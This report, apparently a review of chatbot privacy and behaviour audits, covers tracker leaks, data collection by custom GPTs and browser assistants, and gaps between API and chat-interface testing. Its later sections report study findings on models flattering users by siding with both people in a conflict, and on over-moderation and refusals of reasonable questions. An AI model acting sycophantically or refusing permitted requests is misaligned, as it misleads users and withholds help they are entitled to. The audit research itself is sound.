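| | Submit a prompt | Reopen an old chat | Delete a chat | Scroll | Click another button |
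| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZenoChat | Leak | Leak | No | Leak | Leak |
| You.com | Leak | Leak | No | Leak | Leak |
| Kimi | Leak | Leak | No | Leak | Leak |
| Genspark | Leak | Leak | No | Leak | Leak |
| DeepSeek | Leak | Leak | No | No | No |
| Writesonic | Leak | Leak | Leak | n/a | n/a |
| QuillBot | No | Leak | No | No | No |
| Manus | No | Leak | No | No | No |
| ChatOn | No | Leak | No | n/a | n/a |

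Six of the nine platforms leaked a prompt or title when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked when the user reopened an old chat. Testing only prompt submission would have missed QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn, but also reopening an old chat would have caught all three. Deleting, scrolling and clicking revealed no other leaking platforms.

The one-third miss rate for one-prompt audits can't be generalised to all leaky chatbots, because the researchers selected these nine after their longer sessions had already found leaks. They left out ChatGPT and Grok, which had removed the relevant trackers by then, and Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where the title is just the name of the character the user is talking to. The table also excludes the specialised platforms.

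The selection also makes it less surprising that one extra step was enough. The earlier sessions consisted mainly of submitting prompts and switching between chats, so a platform that leaked data only on deletion or scrolling would have been left out of the test. Scrolling and clicking sent data to no new companies on the platforms where the team tried them, which is still informative, but nobody tried those actions on the twelve general-purpose chatbots that had seemed clean.

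The table shows that DeepSeek leaked on submission but not in the scrolling and clicking sessions, even though those also included a submission. If the table records everything that leaked in a session, DeepSeek's leak doesn't happen every time. That would fit the explanation that the title has to appear before the first page view, and it would mean that repeating the shallow test could sometimes reveal as much as adding a step. The conference's reviewers raised a related concern that the study relied on few measurements and sessions.

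Jazlan and colleagues ran a real one-prompt audit on two of the three "missed" platforms, Manus and ChatOn, and caught both. They found that Manus had sent a word from the prompt to Intercom, a customer-support service, and that ChatOn had sent the conversation to Clarity. They did not test the third platform, QuillBot.

The longer sessions did add recipients. In those sessions, Manus sent the title to Meta and Amplitude, and ChatOn sent it to Google and Amplitude as well as Microsoft. The extra steps therefore matter more to an auditor who wants a list of recipients than to one who only wants to know whether a chatbot leaks.

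### The same chatbots in both audits

The two audits have 19 chatbots in common. The one-prompt audit found readable text or titles reaching third parties on six of them, and the longer sessions found them on nine.

| Found by | Chatbots |
| --- | --- |
| Both audits | Kimi, Manus, Genspark, ChatOn |
| One-prompt audit only | Claude, SeaArt |
| Longer sessions only | ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Character.AI, PolyBuzz |

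The shallow audit's list includes items that are missing from the deep audit's list. This wouldn't happen if a single team had tested longer and longer paths on the same day. Most of the disagreements between the lists have explanations other than depth.

The results for Character.AI and PolyBuzz differ because the studies used different definitions. Jazlan and colleagues searched for text derived from their prompt, which excludes a character's name. DeepSeek leaked when the prompt was submitted in the isolated test, so a one-prompt audit could have caught it. Of the five sites, the extra steps may have made the difference only for ChatGPT and Grok, whose trackers disappeared before Bekos and colleagues could isolate the cause.

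The two chatbots that only the shallow audit caught are harder to explain. Claude's title went to Intercom, which Bekos and colleagues may have left out because they excluded services that don't track users for analytics or advertising, although they did list Intercom as a recipient on two other platforms. SeaArt's leak went to Clarity. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the traffic before searching it. Bekos and colleagues don't mention doing this, so they could have missed some text. SeaArt may also have changed its settings between the two audits.

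A third study, LeakyLM, from the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. Its results for ChatGPT differ from those of the other two studies. It found that ChatGPT sent conversation titles from free accounts to Google Analytics and found nothing sent to Meta. Bekos and colleagues, who tested from the eastern United States, found the title going to Meta and the email going to Google. Jazlan and colleagues found a chat identifier but no title. LeakyLM suggests that which trackers run may depend on the account type, the country or the experimental group to which the company has assigned the user.

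The choice of email provider may also matter. Bekos and colleagues ran their sessions on general-purpose platforms with a Gmail account and, where possible, with an address on their own server. Kimi, ZenoChat, ChatGPT and Manus sent roughly 12 to 24 times as many leaking requests from the Gmail account as from the other account, while three other platforms sent more from the other account. With only one session per account, these differences could be due to chance. If the effect is real, an auditor who uses a single account could get a very misleading rate even at the same audit depth.

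### Private chats

Some chatbots offer a private or temporary mode, which typically keeps the conversation out of the user's history and out of model training. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test on the seven chatbots in their sample that had one. They counted 13 pairings of a chatbot with a third-party domain, and none of those third parties received the user's identity or anything about the conversation.

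The corresponding count for normal chats was 178, but it covers all 20 chatbots, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the reduction. The researchers also recorded normal chats from when the site loaded, but private chats only from when the private session began. In normal mode, Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email to Intercom when the chat page loaded. If someone opens the site and then switches to a private chat, the site may already have sent these details, but the private recording would not include that.

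This may partly explain why the LeakyLM website says the sharing it describes happened whether or not users were in private mode. But its published tables don't give separate results for private chats, so they can't settle the disagreement. A recording that began at page load and continued through the switch would be a better test.

If private chats do share less, a deeper audit that includes them would find a safer path, and could produce a lower estimate of average exposure.

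### Steps that short sessions leave out

Even the longer sessions were fairly short. On Grok, the LeakyLM researchers found an event that fires after three messages and sends the conversation's address and title to a server that forwards them to Meta and TikTok. Bekos and colleagues submitted two prompts per session, so if the event counts only the user's messages, their sessions would have been one message too short to trigger it.

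When a Grok user created a public link to a conversation, TikTok's tracker received text from the messages and the address of a publicly accessible screenshot. Neither of the two larger audits tested sharing. This leak and the three-message event both happened only if the user accepted non-essential cookies.

Audits can easily miss what a site sends to trackers during sign-up. Bekos and colleagues recorded account creation and found that DeepSeek, Manus, Kimi and PolyBuzz sent email addresses to trackers. Jazlan and colleagues started recording after they had created their accounts, and they list no email exposure for any of the four. Tracking scripts can read an address from the registration form, so the results may differ because of when each team started recording.

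A clean browser also lacks any history with Facebook. According to *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI by the law firm Bursor & Fisher on behalf of a ChatGPT user, Meta's tracking code sends different cookies depending on that history. If the visitor is logged in to Facebook, one cookie contains their Facebook ID. The code sends fewer cookies for visitors who recently logged out, and fewer still for those who never had an account. If this is right, an auditor with an empty browser sees the least identifying version of the traffic, however many prompts she submits.

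An auditor should also check who can open a leaked address. The LeakyLM study found that anyone with the link could read guest chats on Grok and the chats of Perplexity users who had not logged in. On ChatGPT and Claude, only the owner could open a conversation unless they had shared it. A critique by the blogger ndurner, also titled *LeakyLM*, argues that leaked links could expose conversations only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The study's researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of trackers reading any conversation. If a conversation's title leaks, however, the recipient has that text without opening the link.

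### What browser tests can't see

All of these audits monitor data as it leaves the user's browser, so they can't show what a company does once the data reaches its servers.

Grok's three-message event partly avoids this problem, because the browser sends the first request and a tester can see it. The onward transfer to Meta and TikTok happens between servers, where the tester can't see it. LeakyLM inferred a similar arrangement for Claude from a configuration file that the website loads. The file indicated that Anthropic's servers would forward events to eleven advertising and analytics services if the user accepted non-essential cookies. It also listed the conversation title among the fields to withhold from Meta. The file is evidence of how Anthropic had set up the system, but it doesn't record whether any data reached those services.

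Companies can also send analytics data through their own web addresses. Jazlan and colleagues saw Microsoft Copilot send Clarity traffic to an address on Copilot's domain. That traffic included message identifiers but no readable text. ChatGPT sent data to an address on its domain in a format with fields for Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services. The researchers classified both as first-party traffic. A browser test can record such requests but can't show whether ChatGPT's servers then pass the data on.

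Chatbot companies can also share conversations without using trackers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two users allege that people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. An auditor using only a browser could not confirm or refute this allegation.

A browser-based list of recipients is therefore a lower bound, even if the auditor tries every path open to a user. She would need records from the chatbot company or the recipients to complete it.

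### Trackers removed since, and the lawsuits

Several of these findings are already out of date, and the count of 21 leaking platforms is from May. Perplexity had stopped using Meta's tracking code by 3 April 2026. Bekos and colleagues verified that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that were collecting conversation titles. After they notified the remaining platforms, TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings to stop the leak, and six others acknowledged the report or forwarded it internally.

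Perplexity made the change three days after a user sued it, Meta and Google in California over the tracking. LeakyLM says the lawsuit probably prompted the change.

OpenAI faced two similar suits in May. Saje Lim filed the first on 5 May, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). Lim withdrew it on 13 May but kept the right to refile, according to *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a blog post from p4sc4l that is credited to ChatGPT. Also on 13 May, Bursor & Fisher filed the second suit for Amargo Couture, who had asked ChatGPT about her health and finances.

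On 19 August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Couture's amended claims. It argued that she was trying to recast common website analytics as eavesdropping tools, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's other main argument, that its terms and privacy policy tell users their prompts may go to third parties. News reports up to early December mention no ruling.

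Two users filed a separate suit against Perplexity on 27 November over its Comet browser. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that the suit concerns a setting meant to control access to browsing history. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the users allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited even with access turned off. This allegedly stopped in a given tab once the user began a conversation with Comet's assistant there. No court has tested these claims, but if they are true, an auditor who went straight to the assistant would record less of this sharing than one who only browsed. An audit that counted only third parties would record none of it, because the data went to Perplexity itself.

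The information Meta allegedly received has mattered in other cases about its tracking code. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge in California let a wiretapping claim against the online pharmacy proceed, ruling that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that Meta collected health-related information. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that in October a judge ruled against drivers who had used the website of the state's motor vehicle department, finding they had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing. For a chatbot, a recorded chat title about someone's medical symptoms would probably be much stronger evidence than the presence of a tracker, and on some platforms an auditor has to reopen a chat to get that evidence.

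## Custom GPTs, connected apps and browser assistants

People can add other developers' software to a chatbot or browser, and each add-on can send their data somewhere new. Testing the chatbot alone never triggers these transfers, and Jazlan and colleagues left extensions and plugins out of their one-prompt audit. Other teams have audited customised versions of ChatGPT and AI assistants that run in a web browser. They found add-ons that request passwords, copy medical records from pages behind a login, or pass users' questions to Google Analytics. However, one assistant received less data from private pages than from public ones.

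### How an add-on changes where data goes

A *custom GPT* is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose, such as suggesting recipes. Some custom GPTs include *Actions*, which are calls to services outside OpenAI. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) describe how these work in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*:

1. The GPT's author adds a specification that describes, in ordinary language, what the outside service does and what inputs it needs.
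2. When a user opens the GPT, ChatGPT loads the specification into the model's context window, the text that the model can draw on when it replies.
3. The user asks a question. The model decides whether to use the Action and takes the inputs from the conversation.
4. ChatGPT sends the inputs to the outside server, and the model uses the result in its reply.

OpenAI's servers make the call in step 4, so a recording of the user's browser traffic would not show it.

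A browser extension sends data from the browser itself. It can run code on every page the user visits, so it can collect text from a news site or a health portal even when no chatbot website is open. Extensions can also read chatbot pages, and Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. An auditor who starts with a clean browser would miss this data collection because the extensions would not be installed.

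### What Actions request

In May 2024, Wu and colleagues collected about 119,000 custom GPTs from 13 sources, mostly unofficial directories. Only about 5,500 of them (4.6%) contained Actions. The team found 4,592 distinct Actions and judged from their web domains that 83% came from someone other than the GPT's author.

The study used a language model to read the Actions' specifications and sort each requested input into one of 145 types of data, rather than running the Actions at scale. Human reviewers checked about 2,000 of these decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

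Half of the Actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 46.5% had one that collected search queries and 6.5% had one that collected email addresses. The researchers also report that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions, or about 0.4% of all GPTs in the study, collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of the credentials were API keys or access tokens, and 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords. One task-management GPT prompted the researchers for a username and password. The stated reason was OAuth, a login standard designed to make sharing a password unnecessary.

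A specification lists the data an Action can request, which may differ from what users send, since a user might leave an optional field empty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could also miss data that an Action collects only when it runs. Two of the Actions could load further Actions. One of these two, from the automation company Zapier, offered access to thousands of others and appeared in 5.65% of GPTs with Actions.

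The researchers chatted with a few GPTs to see how they behaved in practice. Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, had two Actions. One found recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from the advertising service Adzedek, received the user's entire query, including health details.

All the Actions in a GPT share one context window, so information that a user gives for one purpose is available for another. An auditor who tested each Action separately would miss this problem. About 9% of GPTs with Actions had more than one, and in 55% of those the Actions connected to different web domains, so the problem could affect roughly one in twenty GPTs with Actions.

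Another advertising service, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions and collected keywords about the conversation. Wu and colleagues point out that such a service could track a user across GPTs, though they did not observe this.

### What the privacy policies cover

Jazlan and colleagues summarise two audits of custom GPTs, which found that only 5.8% of Actions disclose their data collection in their privacy policies and that over 37% of GPTs have broken traceability between what they transmit and what they disclose.

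The first figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who used a language model to compare each type of data that an Action collected with the Action's privacy policy. They found that 5.8% of Actions had a policy consistent with all of their collection. Almost half had a policy that covered more than half of it, so many of the remaining 94% disclosed some of what they collected. The paper's abstract describes the 5.8% as "clearly disclosing" their practices, but the count includes vague disclosures. One Action in this group had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones.

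The 5.8% is probably also too low, because the language model wrongly flagged many properly disclosed items. Two reviewers checked its labels for 625 items of data. It flagged 98.8% of the items that policies failed to disclose properly, but about 13% of the items it flagged were properly disclosed. Its overall accuracy was 87.4%. If all three figures describe the same pooled sample, about 151 of the items were properly disclosed, and the model wrongly flagged about 73 of them. At that rate, an Action that properly disclosed five items would have only a 4% chance of passing on all five if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, since many involved the same kinds of wording, but they would still lower the measured share of fully consistent Actions.

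The 37% comes from the other audit, *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 parameters they use in calls to outside services. *SkillVet* (2021), an earlier study of add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, calls traceability complete if the privacy policy accounts for all the data an add-on can access, and broken if the policy is missing, its link doesn't work, or it doesn't mention the data at all. If the 2026 audit uses the term in the same way, the two figures are compatible, because few add-ons would disclose everything, a large minority would disclose nothing useful, and the rest would fall in between.

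Many policies are also of little use to a reader. Wu and colleagues found that more than a third appeared on several Actions. Of the policies that appeared at least four times, 27% were empty and 5% were OpenAI's own privacy policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found an accessible policy for 92 of 109 outside domains. Nine of the remaining links were broken, including one placeholder address, and five led only to the service's homepage.

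### Connected apps and tool servers

Newer add-ons often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, six months after Wu and colleagues collected their GPTs. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools with descriptions and input fields, much like an Action's specification. Auditors could survey MCP servers by reading their tool descriptions, but would again learn only what each tool can request.

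To find out what users send, an auditor needs a record of the calls. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a system, GAAP, that keeps one. For each disclosure of private data, its log records the item, the recipient, the time and the inputs to the tool. GAAP is a defence, but an auditor could use the same kind of log.

The log also helps GAAP track disclosures that happen over several steps, which single-step tests miss. Suppose a user's travel app receives her home address on Monday. On Tuesday the model retrieves her itinerary from the app and passes it to a calendar app. The itinerary contains her address, so the calendar app now has it too, even though she never mentioned it that day. When a tool returns data, GAAP checks what the company behind the tool has already received and marks the output as data that may contain it. The log covers only disclosures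 made through GAAP, so it would miss an address that the user had typed into the travel company's website.

### Browser assistants on public and private pages

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants that run as browser extensions. These open a panel beside a web page and can summarise the page or answer questions about it. The published study covers nine: Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, TinaMind and Copilot. An earlier version also included Wiseone. Dataconomy notes that full AI browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, launched later.

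The researchers chose ten public websites, including CNN and Wikipedia, and ten private ones, including a university health portal, Gmail and the tax authority's site. They logged in to the private sites with their own accounts and opened pages with personal information, such as the record of a medical visit. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page, then asked a question about it. A program on their laptop decrypted and recorded the traffic.

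Harpa sent the full page to its own servers on all 20 sites, although it stated on its extension store page that it did not collect or sell user data. Several assistants collected medical records, student grades and whole email threads. Merlin was the only one that also collected what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax refund page.

Perplexity's assistant instead sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. That server wasn't logged in as the user, so it could not obtain the private version. The deeper test was therefore more reassuring than a test on CNN alone, which would have shown the assistant answering questions about the page and might reasonably have led an auditor to assume that Perplexity would receive a medical record too.

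The assistants gave incomplete answers more often on private sites. Vekaria and colleagues suggest that most extensions handle such sites with care, but they found that the assistants failed to read certain enclosed parts of the pages. The answers about Netflix, Tinder and a bank's website may therefore have lacked details because of a technical limitation that a software update could remove.

Five assistants shared information with outside analytics services. Merlin sent the user's exact query to Google Analytics. Merlin and Sider both sent user identifiers to Google Analytics, and TinaMind sent similar data to another Google address. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, an analytics company that offers session replay.

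The table lists the steps an auditor would need to see each result.

| Finding | Step needed |
| --- | --- |
| Harpa sends the full page to its servers | Summarise any public page |
| Harpa and MaxAI send page addresses to Mixpanel | Use the assistant on any public page |
| Merlin sends the user's query to Google Analytics | Ask a question on any public page |
| Assistants collect medical records, grades and emails | Log in to a private site |
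| Perplexity's server cannot obtain the private page | Log in to a private site |
| Merlin collects a Social Security number | Type into a form |
| Harpa and Copilot resend the whole chat history with each query | Ask further questions after the first |

A test on only public pages would have found all the outside recipients but missed the most sensitive content. The auditor had to both log in and fill in a form to discover that Merlin collected form inputs.

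### Which assistants built profiles

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants remembered facts about a user. They invented a user, a rich man from Southern California who was born in the 1980s and liked horse sports. In a search test, they typed facts about him into Google, or directly into the assistant if it did not respond to the search automatically. In two other tests, they only visited pages that hinted at the facts, and in one of these they also asked for summaries. They then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?", first in the same tab and then in a new one.

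Vekaria and colleagues report that Monica and Sider profiled the user on all five attributes (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) in both tabs. The earlier version of the paper also named ChatGPT for Google and Copilot. Harpa used the information only in the same tab, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong evidence of profiling.

The evidence is much stronger for facts the user typed than for pages he visited. In the earlier version's results, Monica and Sider answered "yes" to the questions about age and horse sports in a control test, where the researchers had revealed nothing. Both gave the same answers after browsing alone. The researchers suggest that the assistants may have treated the questions as information about the user. Leftover data could also explain the answers, because the team sometimes had to reuse a Google account and could not confirm that companies had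 deleted its history from their servers. MaxAI's results are better evidence of profiling from browsing, because it answered "no" to every question in the control but "yes" on age and interests after the page visits.

### Whose conduct is the audit about?

Healthy Chef's author added an advertising Action to the GPT, and Adzedek received a user's health details through it. OpenAI's model selected the text, and OpenAI's systems sent it. An auditor could reasonably attribute the disclosure to OpenAI, the GPT's author or Adzedek.

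There is a good case for treating it as OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI decides whether Actions share a context window, what the interface shows and which GPTs its store lists. OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but not for the GPT as a whole. Wu and colleagues found that the interface did not show which Actions a GPT contained, so users could not know whose policies to read. *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that some users wrongly thought the creators of simple GPTs could read their conversations.

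The add-on's maker is also responsible, because it chooses what data to request and controls the data after it arrives. OpenAI may not be able to see what happens on an outside server. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, reports that under a September 2026 update to OpenAI's terms, people who connect their ChatGPT accounts to other services share usage data under those services' terms. The GPT's author may also be responsible, but sometimes only through carelessness. Almost 2% of GPTs with Actions contained an example Action from OpenAI's creation page, and Wu and colleagues think many authors had left it in by accident.

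One observation often supports separate findings about different companies. An Action that requests passwords is evidence about its maker, and its presence in the store despite OpenAI's ban is evidence about OpenAI's enforcement. With browser assistants, the company behind the underlying model usually has less control. Merlin's developer decided to include Google Analytics, and the store that distributes the extension is better able to check it than the model's developer is. Vekaria said in UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?*, an article about the study, that extension stores have no strict vetting process.

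US health and education privacy laws mainly bind healthcare providers, insurers and schools, so they may not apply to an extension that a patient or student installs herself. Vekaria and colleagues describe the collection of medical and student records as violating these laws, but the legal responsibility is less clear than they suggest.

An auditor should also list the services that receive data through add-ons separately from those that receive it through the plain product. ChatGPT could contact all 4,592 Actions in May 2024, but a person who never opened a custom GPT sent no data to any of them. The share of GPTs with Actions, 4.6%, also doesn't measure how often people used them, since a few popular GPTs could account for most conversations.

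## The same model tested through its API and its chat interface

Even without add-ons, a chatbot has several layers of its company's own software around the model. Most tests bypass these layers because researchers usually send prompts through the API, while most people use the *chat interface*, the website or app where they talk to the model. In 2025 and 2026, several teams sent the same prompts both ways and got different results. The direction of the difference depended on the model and the behaviour they measured.

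### The layers around the model

Through the API, a model receives roughly what the developer sends it. In the chat interface, the company adds to the user's message and can also change what happens to the reply. Wang and colleagues list nine layers at which the two can differ. These are the main ones:

| Layer | Chat interface | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt: instructions that the model reads before the conversation | The company writes it | None, unless the developer writes one |
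| Routing: which version of the model or product replies | May depend on the account, the subscription or an experiment | The developer names a model |
| Memory | May include old chats and custom instructions | Only what the developer sends |
| Tools, such as web search | The product may start them automatically | Off unless the developer turns them on |
| Filters and formatting | The company may change the reply before showing it | The developer gets the raw response |

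Outsiders can recreate these layers only in part. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it don't apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats.

Routing can be just as hard to predict. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tried to send 50 patient questions to ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT with its own health features. They selected it by hand each time, but it activated for only 42 questions. The other eight concerned the health of someone other than the person asking. An API test could not have revealed this, because the API has no such feature.

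*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that audits mostly examine either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, and so overlook the components in between. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user. In 96% of them, researchers tested models mainly through APIs.

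### Nine benchmarks on seven systems

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven systems between 6 March and 24 May 2026: two ChatGPT systems (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two modes of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each system received 1,458 test items from nine benchmarks five times through the API and five times through the chat interface, producing about 102,000 replies in total. Six benchmarks covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy.

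The team turned off memory and submitted the prompts almost simultaneously. They also turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they asked it not to search in both the API and the chat interface. They removed the formatting from the chat interface's replies and scored all replies with the same software.

The paper's main text says that every question went into a fresh chat, but an appendix says that the 200 bias questions shared a session, so later ones had conversation history. The shared session probably had little effect on the scores, because the team reran those questions in fresh chats on two systems and got nearly the same results.

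All seven systems scored higher through the API than through the chat interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average difference of 3.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API: two runs were both right or both wrong on a question 96.9% of the time, against 94.8% through the interface. A single run through the interface is therefore a slightly noisier measurement.

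The results varied a lot around this average. Testing seven systems on nine benchmarks gave 63 comparisons. The API scored higher in 52, the interface scored higher in seven, and four were tied. After correction for multiple tests, 40 differences significantly favoured the API and two favoured the interface. Both of these were for GPT 5.3 Instant, on the bias test and a common-sense test.

The choice of surface also changed how the systems ranked. The mean rank correlation between the two surfaces was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both and 0 no relationship. It ranged from 0.07 on school mathematics to 0.96 on two other benchmarks. The rankings changed most where scores were close enough for a small difference to reorder them. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower through the chat interface (90.8%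 against 93.9%).

### The sycophancy test

The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each test item pairs a post from someone the forum judged not to be at fault with a retelling of the same conflict from the opposing side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks.

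The score is the share of pairs in which the model doesn't side with both people, so a higher score means less sycophancy. Haiku scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% through the chat interface, which means it sided with both people in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% through the interface. An auditor who reported the API result as the chatbot's rate would have understated its sycophancy by about half.

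The sycophancy test also accounts for a good part of the overall gap. Averaged across systems, the API's advantage was 11.9 points on that test and about 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks. The API may therefore be a decent approximation of the chat interface for measuring general ability, but not for auditing sycophancy.

### Recreating the interface through the API

API tests require far fewer resources, so auditors would like to make the API behave like the chat interface. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by adding system prompts that people had published or circulated online to their API requests. They had suitable prompts for five of the seven systems.

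The prompts reduced the API's consistency across repeated runs to near the interface's level, but they did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual results in their appendix give smaller averages, 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but support the same conclusion.

If we let positive and negative differences offset each other across those 45 results, adding the prompts reduces the API's average advantage from 3.4 points to about 0.5, because they pushed some scores too low and left others too high. On the sycophancy test, for example, Gemini's fast mode scored 85.8% through the API and 66.8% through the interface. Adding the prompt lowered the API score to 55.9%, well below the interface's. For Claude Opus, the prompt raised the API score from 79.2% to 88.0%, further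 from the interface's 68.1%. System prompts may therefore explain some of the average difference, but an auditor could not rely on these prompts to predict a particular chatbot's behaviour.

The team also varied the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning, on four models and two benchmarks. The randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and the reasoning setting had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. The remaining differences could come from outdated prompts, undisclosed routing or a different version of the model, and an outsider can't tell which.

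### Refusals and warnings

Wang and colleagues mostly found worse results in the interface. For harmful content, however, an extra layer could make the interface safer. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how much Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated their replies to 100 sensitive statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group of topics that included violence and drugs. The researchers ran the test during one week in October 2025 and entered the web prompts by hand because the chatbots blocked their automation.

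For each pair of replies, two human annotators and two AI judges decided which was more moderated. The researchers' examples of moderation include prominent content warnings and shorter answers that redirect the user.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
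| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The evidence that the web interfaces are consistently more restrictive is weaker than Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion suggests, although all three rows show a difference in that direction. The human annotators saw a difference in very few cases, and the AI judges agreed only slightly with them about moderation. If neither the API nor the web interface were more restrictive, splits at least as uneven as the GPT-4o judge's would occur by chance about 12% of the time for Gemini and 47% for ChatGPT. The Claude judge's splits are far too uneven to be chance, but they may partly reflect what that judge counts as moderation.

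A separate classifier, which labelled each reply individually, gave the opposite result for Gemini, labelling 89% of API replies and 78% of web replies as moderated. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of API replies and 86% of web replies as moderated.

A model can also refuse only through the API or only through the chat interface. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but rated the claim 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in six of 20 runs through the API.

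If the web interfaces are more restrictive, an API test would overstate how readily a chatbot gives harmful answers and understate how often it refuses reasonable questions.

### When the direction changes

Klem and Peters provide a useful check on the sycophancy results. In April and May 2026, they tested four models through both the API and the chat interface, partly with the same kind of paired Reddit posts. They used 1,000 pairs, while the audit by Wang and colleagues used 100. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model sided with both people, so a higher number here means more sycophancy.

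| | Wang and colleagues: API | Wang and colleagues: interface | Klem and Peters: API | Klem and Peters: interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14% | 33% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 82% | 43% |

Both teams found that Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API. For GPT 5.3, Wang and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the other direction, while Klem and Peters found a gap of 24 points. DeepSeek was much less sycophantic in its chat interface.

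The two teams used the same API name for GPT 5.3 and tested it in the same month, so the disagreement is hard to explain. Klem and Peters told the models to give only a verdict. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which may not behave like other accounts. The two API figures for GPT 5.3 also differ by 12 points, so the choice between the API and the chat interface can't be the only cause.

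In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT 5.3 Instant on 401 questions about bias and safety. With web search off, the chat interface was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on reduced accuracy by up to 8 points and made the chat interface more accurate than the API on one benchmark. The bias result with search off is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found for the same model, possibly because Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in.

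Search also affects which sources people see. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's API and chat replies to the same health question shared only about 11% of their cited web pages. But two replies from the same interface shared only 17% to 18%, so most of the variation would have occurred without switching interfaces. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, also concludes that the sources cited through APIs are not a proxy for those consumers see.

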